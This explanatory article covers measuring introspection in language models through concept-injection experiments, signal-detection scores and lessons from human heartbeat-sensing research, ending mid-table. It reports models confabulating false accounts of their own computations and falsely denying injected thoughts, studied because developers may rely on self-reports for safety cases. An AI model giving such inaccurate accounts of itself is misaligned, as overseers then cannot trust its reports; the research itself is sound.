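# Accuracy, confidence and awareness as separate dimensions of machine introspection

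## Self-reports, internal states and how a report can be checked

Introspection is the observation of one's own mental states. People use it to answer questions such as "are you nervous?" or "how sure are you?" Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A self-report is a person's or model's statement about its own states, abilities or tendencies. Researchers who study machine introspection investigate when a model's self-reports should be believed.

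Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reproduces a typical one. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told the model Claude Opus 4.1 that he could insert "thoughts" into its processing, and asked whether it detected any. In one of its answers the model reported no such thought and added: "My cognitive process feels normal." That short answer raises three separate questions:

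- accuracy: is the report right, when someone compares it with an independent record of the state it describes?
- self-rated ability: how good does the model claim to be at noticing such things?
- awareness: when the model attaches a confidence rating to each report, is the rating higher for right reports than for wrong ones?

Psychologists who study how people sense their own heartbeat were the first to separate accuracy, confidence and awareness. They use "awareness" as a technical term for how well confidence matches correctness, which implies nothing about conscious experience.

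These questions matter in practice because AI developers may want to use self-reports as evidence of safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A developer making such an argument needs evidence about what goes on inside a model, and the easiest way to get some is to ask the model, for example, whether it is unsure of an answer or has aims its developer did not intend.

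Some oversight of AI systems already depends on models' self-reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of self-critique, where a model reviews its own answer. This works only if the model can audit the process that produced the answer. Asking a model for its confidence likewise assumes that it can assess its own uncertainty.

### Activations, and what it means to alter them

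A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the ones it receives. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The numbers that pass between the layers are the model's activations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the smaller models that Ferrara tested, has 28 layers and carries 3,584 numbers per token from each layer to the next. Training fixes the rules of the arithmetic, which stay the same across conversations, while the activations change with every input. Researchers who write about a model's "internal state" usually mean its activations.

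Someone who runs the model on their own machines can record its activations, which a user reading the answer never sees, and can also change them partway through a computation. The program stops between two layers, overwrites some of the activations, and runs the remaining layers on the result. It may set activations to zero, scale them, add random noise, or copy in values from another run.

In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers had Claude complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found the concept "rabbit" in the model's internal state before it had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When they subtracted the part of the state representing "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green" at the same point, the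 line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

To do this, a researcher needs to know which pattern of numbers stands for which concept. One method is subtraction. Lindsey recorded the activations produced by a text in capital letters and by a comparison text, and took the difference as the pattern for "all caps". Concept injection means adding such a pattern to the model's activations while it is processing something unrelated. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens the procedure to "targeted digital neurosurgery". It lets the experimenter set one particular internal state and then ask the model about it, which no psychologist can do with a human subject.

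### Asking a model and checking it

When a user asks Claude how it worked out that 36 plus 59 is 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its exact last digit. Claude's explanation describes a valid way to add, but it is false as a report of how Claude got the answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately, without such text to guide it.

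A reader can't detect the error from the conversation alone. Reports about passing states have the same problem, because training text contains many passages in which people describe what they notice and feel. A model can therefore produce a convincing description whether or not it matches anything happening inside the model. Psychologists call an invented account like this a confabulation, and Lindsey uses the word for models too. Asking more questions doesn't help much, since each answer is another self-report that is just as doubtful. Consistent answers are also weak evidence, because a model could describe carrying the 1 every time it was asked, even if it did no such thing.

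Denials are no easier to interpret. A model might say "My cognitive process feels normal" when it has nothing unusual to notice, when it has missed an alteration, or when it has registered the alteration but failed to report it. Some models may also deny having any mental states because of how they represent what they are, regardless of what the experimenter has done to them. Shiller (2026) examines this last kind of denial in *LLM Introspection*, a review of a year of injection experiments, and describes the overall results as "fairly messy".

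The reader of a self-report has no record of the model's internal state apart from the model's own words. Ferrara points out that in AI benchmarks generally, without an independent reference, a true report and one that only sounds true get the same score. In one of Lindsey's examples, the experimenter injected the concept "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Someone who saw only the reply might take the second sentence for an odd flourish, but with the experimenter's log they would know that the denial was false and that the injection had still affected the wording.

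Researchers can get a record in several ways. They can read the activations, as they did for the sum, but this is slow and incomplete. Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, and its method captured only a fraction of the model's total computation. Altering the activations is quicker, because the experimenter already knows what a correct report would contain. For abilities and tendencies, the record is the model's behaviour. For example, researchers can check a model's prediction that it will get 80 percent on a test by giving it the test.

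Alteration also has drawbacks. Lindsey notes that injection puts a model in a setting unlike any it meets in training or use, so results may not carry over to ordinary conditions. The log also records only what the experimenter did. It can be used to check the claim in the opening example that no thought had been inserted, but not the claim that the model's processing "feels normal".

Of the three dimensions, only self-rated ability can be measured just by asking the model, because it consists of the model's claims about itself. To measure accuracy or awareness, someone must also establish which reports were right.

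### Hits, false alarms and discrimination

Knowing what was altered is still not enough if every run contains an alteration, because a model that always answers yes would be right every time. Experimenters therefore include sham runs, in which they ask the model the same question without altering anything. Ferrara pairs each altered run with a sham run on the same test item, so that differences between items cannot explain differences between answers. Experiments on human perception have long included similar runs, called catch trials.

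Two proportions then summarise the answers. The hit rate, H, is the share of altered runs on which the model reports a change. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sham runs on which it does so. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, combines them into a single measure called d' (pronounced "d prime"):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

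Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes the effect of how readily the model answers yes. Under the formula's assumptions, the model has some amount of internal evidence on every run that something has changed. The amount varies by chance, following a bell curve centered at 0 on sham runs. An alteration moves the whole curve up by d' standard deviations. The model reports a change whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, c. Then z(F) equals −c and z(H) equals d' − c, so the subtraction cancels c and leaves d', the distance between the two curves.

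The other common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (F) as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen altered run a higher score than a randomly chosen sham run, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The score can be graded, such as the model's stated probability that something changed. If the model only answers yes or no, AUROC is (1 + H − F)/2.

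The table applies both measures to six imaginary models, each with 100 altered runs and 100 sham runs.

| Model's behaviour | "Yes" on altered runs | "Yes" on sham runs | d' | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always answers no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fairly cautious | 60 | 10 | 1.53 | 0.75 |
| Quick to answer yes | 90 | 40 | 1.53 | 0.75 |
| Very cautious | 20 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.60 |
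| Always right | 100 | 0 | 5.15 | 1.00 |

The model that always answers yes has a perfect hit rate, but its answers carry no information because it also answers yes on sham runs, where nothing was altered. Altered runs alone would not reveal this. The model that always answers no is correct on every sham run, but its answers are equally uninformative.

The third and fourth models distinguish altered runs from sham runs equally well, although their hit rates are 60 and 90 percent. The fourth has a lower threshold for reporting an alteration, so it produces more hits but also four times as many false alarms. A developer might still prefer one to the other, depending on whether a missed alteration or a needless alert does more harm.

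The bottom two rows need a correction because z is infinite for proportions of exactly 0 or 1. Ferrara replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of runs of each kind. With N = 100, the rates become 0.005 and 0.995, and d' is 5.15. This is the highest value an experiment of this size can produce, so it indicates no errors in 200 runs rather than a measured distance.

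The correction also distorts the row above it, where the very cautious model gets a higher d' than the two models with an AUROC of 0.75. Its d' also depends on the number of runs. With 1,000 runs of each kind and the same rates, its d' would rise to 2.45 while its AUROC stayed at 0.60. AUROC is safer when a model almost never changes its answer, and Ferrara relies on it in such cases.

Neither measure shows how a model arrives at its answers. An altered model may write something strange and then infer from that text, as any outside reader could, that something is wrong. It would score above chance without examining its internal state.

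AUROC also measures awareness. Here it compares right and wrong reports instead of altered and sham runs, using the model's confidence in each report as the score. A value of 0.5 means that the model's confidence does no better than chance at separating its right reports from its wrong ones.

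## Three measures of how well people sense their own heartbeat

Interoception is sensing signals from inside one's body, such as the heartbeat, breathing or stomach pains. Most research on it concerns the heartbeat, because heartbeats are frequent, distinct and easy to record. A fingertip sensor or an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity, records every beat, and the experimenter can compare this record with what the person reports.

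For a long time researchers defined and measured the ability to sense one's own heartbeat inconsistently. In *Knowing your own heart*, Garfinkel, Seth and colleagues (2015) tested a model that divides this ability into three dimensions, using 80 volunteers. Accuracy was how well each volunteer detected their heartbeat. Self-rated ability, which heartbeat researchers call "sensibility", was how good the volunteers believed they were at sensing their bodies. Awareness was how closely their confidence followed their performance.

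### The tests and their scores

*Discrepancies between dimensions of interoception in autism* (Garfinkel, Tiley and colleagues, 2016) describes the same laboratory's procedure. In the heartbeat counting task, the volunteer sits quietly and, without taking their pulse, counts the heartbeats they feel between a start and a stop signal. They do this six times, for periods of 25 to 50 seconds.

Most researchers score each period with this formula and then average the results:

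score = 1 − |recorded − counted| / recorded

If the sensor records 70 beats and the volunteer counts 56, the error is 14 beats and the score is 1 − 14/70 = 0.80. A perfect count scores 1 and a count of zero scores 0.

*Knowing your own heart* has a slightly different formula, which divides the error by the average of the two numbers:

score = 1 − |recorded − counted| / ((recorded + counted) / 2)

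The same volunteer now scores 1 − 14/63 = 0.78. Under the usual formula, counting 14 beats too many costs as much as missing 14. Under the 2015 formula the extra beats cost less, giving a score of 0.82, and a volunteer who counts nothing gets −1 instead of 0. The choice makes little practical difference. Zamariola, Maurage and colleagues (2018), in *Interoceptive accuracy scores from the heartbeat counting task are problematic*, computed both scores for a sample of 572 students and found a correlation of 0.985 between them. (A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that one score gives no help in predicting the other along a straight line.)

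In the heartbeat discrimination task, the volunteer hears ten short tones, each triggered by their own heartbeat, and says whether the tones are in or out of time with their heart. In-time tones come about 250 milliseconds after the R-wave, the tall spike in an ECG that marks each beat, and out-of-time tones about 550 milliseconds after. In the 2016 study, each volunteer judged 15 sequences. Someone who can't feel their heartbeat should get about half of them right.

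After each trial of either task, the volunteer marks their confidence on a line running from a total guess to complete confidence. The average of these marks is one measure of self-rated ability. For another, the laboratory used part of the Body Perception Questionnaire, which lists 45 bodily sensations and asks how often the person is aware of each, from "never" to "always".

To measure awareness, researchers compare each confidence rating with performance on that trial. For the discrimination task, they compute an AUROC from the confidence ratings on right and wrong answers. The counting task produces errors of different sizes rather than right or wrong answers, so researchers usually correlate each person's confidence with their score across the counting periods.

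### Evidence for and against separate dimensions

Garfinkel, Seth and colleagues found that the three dimensions were distinct. Awareness and self-rated ability only partly predicted accuracy, and the dimensions corresponded significantly only among the most accurate volunteers. This limits the use of self-ratings as a substitute for testing. They were informative for people who sensed their heartbeat well, but an outsider would need the test to identify those people.

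The subgroup result is less certain than the overall one. A relationship can be statistically significant in one subgroup and not in another even when its true strength is the same in both, especially when the subgroups come from a sample of only 80 people.

The pattern also depends on the task. Forkmann, Scherer and colleagues (2016), in *Making sense of what you sense*, tested 159 healthy people on heartbeat counting, heartbeat discrimination or both. The three dimensions did not correlate on the counting task but correlated moderately on the discrimination task. The researchers still treated them as distinct, which is reasonable because even a correlation of 0.5 means that one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

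Other studies tested whether people who sense one organ well also sense others well. Garfinkel, Manassei and colleagues (2016) compared the heart with breathing in *Interoceptive dimensions across cardiac and respiratory axes*. People who were accurate about one were not especially accurate about the other. Awareness did carry over, in that people whose confidence matched their performance on the heartbeat test tended to show the same match on the breathing test. A larger study by Banellis, Nikolova and colleagues (2026), *Interoceptive ability is uncorrelated across respiratory and cardiac axes*, also found no relation between people's ability to sense the heart and their ability to sense breathing. The review *There is no such thing as interoception* cites similar results for the stomach, pain and temperature, and treats them as evidence against a single underlying ability.

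Accuracy can also exceed awareness within one task. Azevedo, Aglioti and Lenggenhager (2016), in *Participants’ above-chance recognition of own-heart sound combined with poor metacognitive awareness*, recorded the hearts of 27 people with a Doppler device, which turns blood flow into sound. They played each person 30 short clips, half from their own heart and half from someone else's, and asked after each clip whether the heart was their own. The two hearts differed in rate by about 1.5 beats per minute on average, so knowing one's own heart rate was little help. Seventeen people got at least 20 clips right, which someone guessing would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing.

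The participants' average d' was 0.80. Azevedo and colleagues measured awareness on the same scale with a statistic called meta-d'. This is the d' that would account for a person's confidence ratings if the ratings drew on all the evidence behind the answers. Meta-d' averaged only 0.30. The participants said they had mostly guessed or followed their intuition. Three of them consistently mistook the other person's heart for their own, and their confidence did not differ significantly from that of the people who were right. Three people are too few to show that confidence was equal, but the gap between d' and meta-d' was significant in the whole group.

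Hartmann, Proposito and colleagues (2026), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Generalize From Pain to Interoceptive Abilities*, found a clearer link between confidence and accuracy. Among their 88 students, those with higher counting scores were also more confident, with a correlation of 0.38. They also tested whether a fake painkiller would change people's sense of their heartbeat as well as their sense of pain. They gave the pill to half the students, and it made no difference to any of the three dimensions.

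This correlation compares people with one another. Better counters tended to be more confident, which could be true even if no student knew which of their own counts were good. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also correlated confidence with accuracy within each student, and the average of these correlations was significantly above zero. They could do this for only 56 students, some of whom had given as few as three confidence ratings. With three pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation is stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, more than a quarter of the time. The average over 56 students is therefore some evidence of awareness, but a single student's correlation is very little evidence of whether that student was aware.

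The instructions may have strengthened the link. The experimenters told students to report only beats they felt and never to guess. A student who then reports ten beats in half a minute can conclude, without any special insight, that they missed most of their heartbeats. *Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy* (Ferentzi, Vig and colleagues, 2025) found a similar correlation of 0.42 between counting scores and confidence among about 70 students. The same students' confidence was not significantly related to their performance on two other heartbeat tests.

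### Scoring well without feeling anything

All these comparisons rely on the accuracy score, and the counting score has a serious flaw, because people can score well without feeling their heartbeat. Imagine a woman who can't feel her heart at all but knows that it usually beats about 70 times a minute. In a 45-second test she judges the time well and reports 52 beats. Her heart is actually beating 76 times a minute, so the sensor records 57, and she scores 0.91. A man with the same heart rate feels 34 of his 57 beats, reports that number, and scores 0.60. Ferentzi and colleagues followed earlier researchers in classing anyone above 0.85 as a "heartbeat perceiver", which would include the woman but not the man.

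Zamariola and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in 572 students. The students' hearts beat about 77 times a minute on average, but they reported only about 50. More than 95 percent counted too few beats, so the score mostly reflected how willing they were to report a beat. The correlation between recorded and reported beats across students was only 0.16.

That low correlation doesn't prove the students were guessing. If one person feels 60 percent of their beats and another feels 90 percent, their counts will differ mainly because of those percentages and only slightly because of their heart rates. The correlation across people would then be low even if everyone honestly reported what they felt.

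The score also depends on heart rate. If two people both report 50 beats in a minute, but one person's heart beat 60 times and the other's 90, they score 0.83 and 0.56. In the students' data, people with slower hearts tended to score higher.

Stronger evidence comes from pacemaker patients, whose heart rates an experimenter can set. This is the closest human equivalent to concept injection, although it changes a state of the body rather than the mind. Zamariola and colleagues describe an experiment in which Windmann and colleagues (1999) set patients' hearts to 50, 75 or 110 beats a minute. The number of beats the patients reported did not change with the setting. They seem to have relied on what they knew about heart rates or what they expected theirs to be.

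Other findings also suggest that beliefs influence the counts. In *The heart rate discrimination task*, Legrand, Nikolova and colleagues (2021) cite experiments in which false feedback changed people's beliefs about their heart rate but not the rate itself. They also note that knowing one's heart rate, as doctors and athletes are more likely to, can affect the counting score. Larsson, Esposito and colleagues, including Garfinkel herself, accept the criticism in *Sensitivity to changes in rate of heartbeats*, writing that reporting bias and knowledge of the expected heart rate can influence counting.

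Legrand and colleagues decided to measure these beliefs instead of trying to exclude them. In each trial of their task, a volunteer attends to their heart for five seconds while a sensor records its rate. The volunteer then hears tones at a faster or slower rate, says which it is, and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. A computer changes the difference between tones and heart from trial to trial, depending on the answers. Leaving aside occasional slips, the model of the volunteer's answers is:

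P("faster") = Φ((Δ − α) / β)

Here Δ is the rate of the tones minus the true heart rate, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The bias, α, is the value of Δ at which the volunteer is equally likely to say "faster" or "slower". A larger β means a less precise belief.

For the 223 volunteers, α averaged −7 beats per minute, so a typical volunteer with a heart rate of 70 would feel that tones at 63 matched it. Tones at 66 would seem too fast, even though they are slower than the heart. With a β of 10, for example, the volunteer would wrongly call them "faster" 62 percent of the time.

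The same people also compared one series of tones with another, which requires similar timing and memory but no sensing of the heart. Their judgements about the heart were more biased and less precise than those about tones, and their confidence matched their performance less well. General difficulty with timing or memory therefore can't explain all the errors.

This task still doesn't show whether a volunteer feels their heart. A person at rest who doesn't feel their heartbeat but correctly believes it is about 70 beats a minute would show little bias. Legrand and colleagues accept this and describe the result as the accuracy and precision of a person's beliefs about their heart.

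### Weak agreement between the tests

Discrimination is less open to this kind of guessing, because knowing one's heart rate doesn't reveal whether a tone falls in time with a beat. But people feel their heartbeat at different moments after the R-wave, and the standard test treats a delay of 250 milliseconds as "in time" for everyone. Someone who feels each beat late may therefore hear the wrong set of tones as simultaneous. Legrand and colleagues report that detection improves when researchers adjust the delays to each person. The volunteer must also attend to a sound and a faint bodily sensation at once, which may be hard for reasons unrelated to interoception.

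*The relationship between heartbeat counting and heartbeat discrimination* (Hickman, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2020) pooled 22 studies that had used both tasks. It found only a small relation between people's accuracy on the two, which suggests that the tasks don't measure a single ability. The relation was moderate for confidence, which seven studies had measured on both tasks. Six studies had measured awareness on both, and the paper found no relation between those scores.

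Ferentzi and colleagues compared counting with two less common tests. One was a version of discrimination with six different delays. In the other, people counted their beats for a short interval and then chose between a range, such as seven to nine beats, and the answer "fewer". Because the range was right on some trials and too high on others, the researchers could calculate a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a d'. This d' correlated at about 0.4 with the counting score, while the six-delay test was unrelated to either. On each test, between 12 and 29 percent of the students qualified as heartbeat perceivers, but only one student qualified on all three.

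Some of this disagreement may be noise. The volunteers without autism in the 2016 study got 62 percent of their discrimination trials right, or about nine out of 15. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 30 percent of the time. The awareness score is even noisier, because it compares confidence on about nine right answers with confidence on about six wrong ones. A person with no awareness would have an AUROC below 0.34 or above 0.66 roughly one time in three.

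Noise makes different measures look more independent than they are. If reliability is the correlation that a test would have with a repeat of itself, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 between the dimensions they measure would appear as 0.19. In a sample of 80 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.22 to be statistically significant. Researchers could therefore miss a substantial correlation and conclude that the two dimensions are distinct.

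Noise can't explain all of the disagreement between tests, however. Ring and Brener (2018) compared heartbeat counting with a six-delay version of the discrimination test. Each test gave reliable scores, but the scores on one were unrelated to those on the other. Ring and Brener concluded that counting and detecting heartbeats are distinct processes. A finding that "interoceptive accuracy" does or doesn't go with confidence is therefore a finding about one particular test.

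### Attention and accuracy

Murphy, Catmur and Bird (2019) point out in *Classifying individual differences in interoception* that questionnaire scores and confidence ratings don't usually correlate with each other either, although researchers had used both to measure self-rated ability. Confidence is sometimes related to accuracy, but scores on the Body Perception Questionnaire typically aren't. The paper's explanation is that confidence ratings concern accuracy, whereas the questionnaire concerns attention, or how often a person notices their body.

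They therefore proposed classifying every measure by whether it assesses accuracy or attention, and whether it does so objectively or by self-report.

| | Objective measure | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how correctly the person senses the signal | Heartbeat counting or discrimination | Confidence ratings, or items such as "I can always accurately perceive when my heart is beating fast" |
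| Attention: how often the person notices the signal | Prompts during daily life that ask what the person is attending to | Questions about how often the person notices the force of their heartbeat |

The objective measure of attention is the weakest part of this scheme. No sensor records what a person is attending to, so the prompts still rely on self-report, though about the present moment rather than general habits. Using such prompts, Poerio and colleagues (2024) found in *Interoceptive attention and mood in daily life* that people attended to bodily signals about 20 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for sounds. People's answers in the moment correlated with how attentive to their bodies they said they were in general, but not with accuracy. This supports treating attention and accuracy separately.

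Garfinkel, Tiley and colleagues compared 20 autistic adults with 20 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults counted their heartbeats less accurately but scored much higher on the Body Perception Questionnaire. The researchers put both scores on a common scale and subtracted the accuracy score from the questionnaire score. They called the difference "trait prediction error" and interpreted a positive value as a tendency to overestimate one's ability.

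But the questionnaire measures how often people notice their heartbeat, not how well they think they can sense it. An anxious man may notice his heart pounding many times a day and still count its beats badly. A woman who hardly ever thinks about her heart may count well when asked. If he answers "always" and she answers "never", both are telling the truth, but subtracting one score from the other would label him overconfident and her underconfident.

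For this reason, Murphy and colleagues argue that a measure of awareness must compare a belief with an objective measure of the same thing. Confidence in a heartbeat count can be compared with the accuracy of that count, and self-reported attention with attention sampled during the day. The results for the autistic adults also suggest that the measures differ, since this group had a much larger trait prediction error than the other group but similar awareness as measured by confidence on each trial. Murphy and colleagues allow that the mismatch between attention and accuracy may still be useful to clinicians. Someone who notices their heart constantly but senses it poorly might need different treatment from someone with misplaced confidence in their counts.

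### Whether awareness is a separate dimension

Researchers calculate awareness from accuracy and confidence, so it is fair to ask whether it adds anything to them. For a simple difference between two scores, such as trait prediction error, the answer is no. If both scores are on a common scale, then for any other quantity y:

r(difference, y) = (r(questionnaire, y) − r(accuracy, y)) / √(2 − 2 × r(questionnaire, accuracy))

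Garfinkel, Tiley and colleagues found that lasting anxiety correlated at 0.58 with the questionnaire and −0.47 with discrimination accuracy, while the questionnaire and accuracy correlated at −0.17. The formula gives 1.05/√2.34, or 0.69, which is exactly the correlation they reported between anxiety and trait prediction error. This correlation is stronger than either of the separate ones with anxiety, but it adds no information to them.

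Awareness measured trial by trial depends instead on which answers received high confidence. The next table shows three imaginary people who each get 12 of 20 discrimination trials right. Each gives a confidence of 70 on ten trials and 30 on the other ten, so they also have the same average confidence.

| Person | Right answers rated 70 | Wrong answers rated 70 | Accuracy | Average confidence | Awareness (AUROC) |
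|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 0 | 60% | 50 | 0.92 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 60% | 50 | 0.50 |
| Carla | 2 | 8 | 60% | 50 | 0.08 |

Anna tends to be more confident when she is right, Ben's confidence is unrelated to whether he is right, and Carla tends to be more confident when she is wrong. These differences can't be inferred from their accuracy and average confidence, so in this sense awareness is a separate dimension.

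The awareness score isn't fully independent of accuracy, though. A person who is always right has no awareness score, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. When a person is purely guessing, right answers are luck, so confidence can't predict which answers are right. People near chance on a heartbeat test therefore tend to have awareness scores near 0.5, however well they judge themselves in general. This may partly explain why *Knowing your own heart* reports correspondence only in the most accurate subgroup.

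Bias in accuracy can also lower awareness. Take again the volunteer whose heart beats at 70 but who believes it beats at 63. Tones at 60 and 66 are equally far from 63, so the volunteer should be about equally confident in judging them, but will usually be right about the first and wrong about the second. The mistaken belief would lower the volunteer's awareness score even if they judged perfectly well how far each tone was from 63.

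Meta-d' partly solves this problem because it puts awareness on the same scale as accuracy. Azevedo and colleagues found a meta-d' of 0.30 and a d' of 0.80, so people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well than their accuracy would allow. They also found that meta-d' correlated with scores on the counting task (r = 0.40), while d' did not (r = 0.03), though they advise caution because the sample was small.

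It is harder to say whether awareness is a lasting trait of a person. The best evidence that it is comes from the comparison of heart and breathing, in which awareness carried over between organs but accuracy didn't. If awareness merely reflected accuracy, it should not have carried over either. However, Hickman and colleagues found no relation between awareness on counting and awareness on discrimination, although both tests concern the heart. It would be odd for a trait to extend from heartbeats to breathing but not from one heartbeat test to another. The missing relation may be due to the different ways of computing awareness and to the short tests, as counting usually gives only three to six trials per person. The evidence so far supports measuring awareness separately on each task rather than assuming that someone who shows it on one task will show it on another.

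### Requirements for other research on self-reports

Heartbeat researchers learned several of these lessons after years of using flawed measures. The lessons apply to any study of self-reports, including self-reports by language models.

Researchers need an independent record of the state being reported, such as an ECG or an experimenter's log of injected concepts. Where no such record exists, as with attention, agreement between two self-reports shows only that the reports are consistent with each other.

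Experimenters also need to know how well someone could do by guessing. Strict instructions not to guess help only if people follow them. Hartmann and colleagues asked students afterwards whether they had guessed, but the answers were also self-reports. A better control makes general knowledge useless, as the recognition test did by matching the two hearts' rates, or changes the state without telling the subject, as the pacemaker experiment did. Garfinkel, Tiley and colleagues took the simpler precaution of always running the counting task before the discrimination task, so that the tones couldn't reveal the volunteer's heart rate. Language models may also guess well, so experiments on them need similar controls.

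Finally, a confidence question must be about the same thing as the test. Suppose a researcher asks a model how often it notices its own thoughts, then tests whether it can detect injected concepts. A mismatch between the two would resemble trait prediction error, and would not show whether the model knows when its reports are right. To learn that, the researcher must ask for a confidence rating with every report, and collect enough right and wrong reports to compare their ratings.

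## Accuracy: do models' reports match what happens inside them?

Concept injection is the language-model counterpart of the pacemaker experiment. Other groups have since repeated, varied and disputed Lindsey's experiment on Claude, and their results range from no detection to almost perfect detection.

### Concept injection in Claude

Lindsey first needed a pattern of activations for each concept. He took 50 random words and gave the model the prompt "Tell me about", followed by one of the words. He recorded the activations at one layer just before the model began to answer, and subtracted the average for other words:

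pattern for "bread" = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. Lindsey then added the pattern to the activations at the same layer while the model processed a different text:

new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

According to the prompt, an experimenter could inject thoughts into the model's network and would do so on half of the trials. The model was then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model wrote its answer.

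Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey injected the pattern about two thirds of the way through the layers, at a strength of 2 or 4. It usually missed weaker injections, and very strong ones produced garbled text or answers dominated by the concept. With "vegetables" injected, for example, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to meet four conditions:

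- it affirmed that the model noticed an injected thought
- it named the right concept
- it claimed detection before it mentioned the concept
- it was coherent

The condition about order excludes cases in which a model merely reacts to its own odd wording. In one answer, Opus 4.1 first denied any injection, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

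By these criteria, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of injections at the best layer and strength. The models that Anthropic had released to users gave no false alarms in 100 sham runs, although this result is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

These figures make a "yes" from Opus 4.1 far more informative than a "no". Suppose an experimenter alters 100 runs and leaves 100 alone, and the model detects 20 of the alterations without any false alarms. Every "yes" is then correct. But the model also answers "no" 180 times, and in 80 of those runs, or 44 percent, there was an injection. (The real share of detections is somewhat higher than 20 percent, because Lindsey's criteria also required the right name.)

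The low false-alarm rate depends on training. Lindsey also tested unreleased variants of the same models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some often claimed to detect thoughts on sham runs, though the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 still had significantly more hits than false alarms. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, also gave many false alarms, and none had more hits than false alarms.

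Results also varied with the concept and the question. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected random patterns with no known meaning only when they were much stronger, and even then it reported only nine in 100. Lindsey also asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injection.

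### No detection in eight open-weight models

Ferrara's study of August 2026 found no such ability in eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The models came from seven developers and had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave each model an ordinary benchmark question, altered its activations partway through the computation, and asked whether anything had changed. His alterations did not represent concepts, and in the main tests he made them at layer 16.

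The largest test used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs. The hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 0.0014, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5007. With so many pairs, Ferrara could also estimate that any advantage over guessing was below 0.0015. A smaller test on all eight models, with 508 pairs, gave a d' of 0.0000.

Qwen and Mistral failed in opposite ways. In the test of all eight models, every readable answer from Qwen denied any change, though its stated confidence did differ between altered and sham runs. Mistral reported a change in 95 percent of altered runs and 90 percent of sham runs. Some other models often failed to answer in the required format, and the estimates depended on how Ferrara treated these failures. In the larger test, the pooled d' was 0.004 if he left such answers out and −0.12 if he counted them as evidence of nothing,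 and neither figure indicates detection.

Ferrara then checked whether the alteration left any trace for a model to report. He trained linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. On 48 new examples, the probes distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8 percent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 percent in Mistral. Guessing would give 50 percent. Probes that read later layers made no errors, so the trace hadn't faded before the model answered.

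He also checked that his test could detect accurate reporting. He trained a copy of Qwen to report alterations, using 400 random patterns, and it was right on all 200 test runs, 100 with new patterns and 100 shams.

Ferrara correctly concludes that the information is in the activations but doesn't reach the model's output. However, the probes are weak evidence that the models had an ability they failed to use. Each probe was trained on 144 labelled examples, while the models received none. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that even an untrained network can contain a readable trace. They altered one of nine sentences inside a network with random weights and trained a probe to identify which one. Such a network can't report anything because it has learned nothing, yet the probe was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent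 for guessing.

### Separate components for whether and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, got much better results from models no larger than Ferrara's. Their prompts listed ten labelled tokens, and on each run they either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue.

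| Model | Named the right token (altered runs) | Answered "none" (unaltered runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
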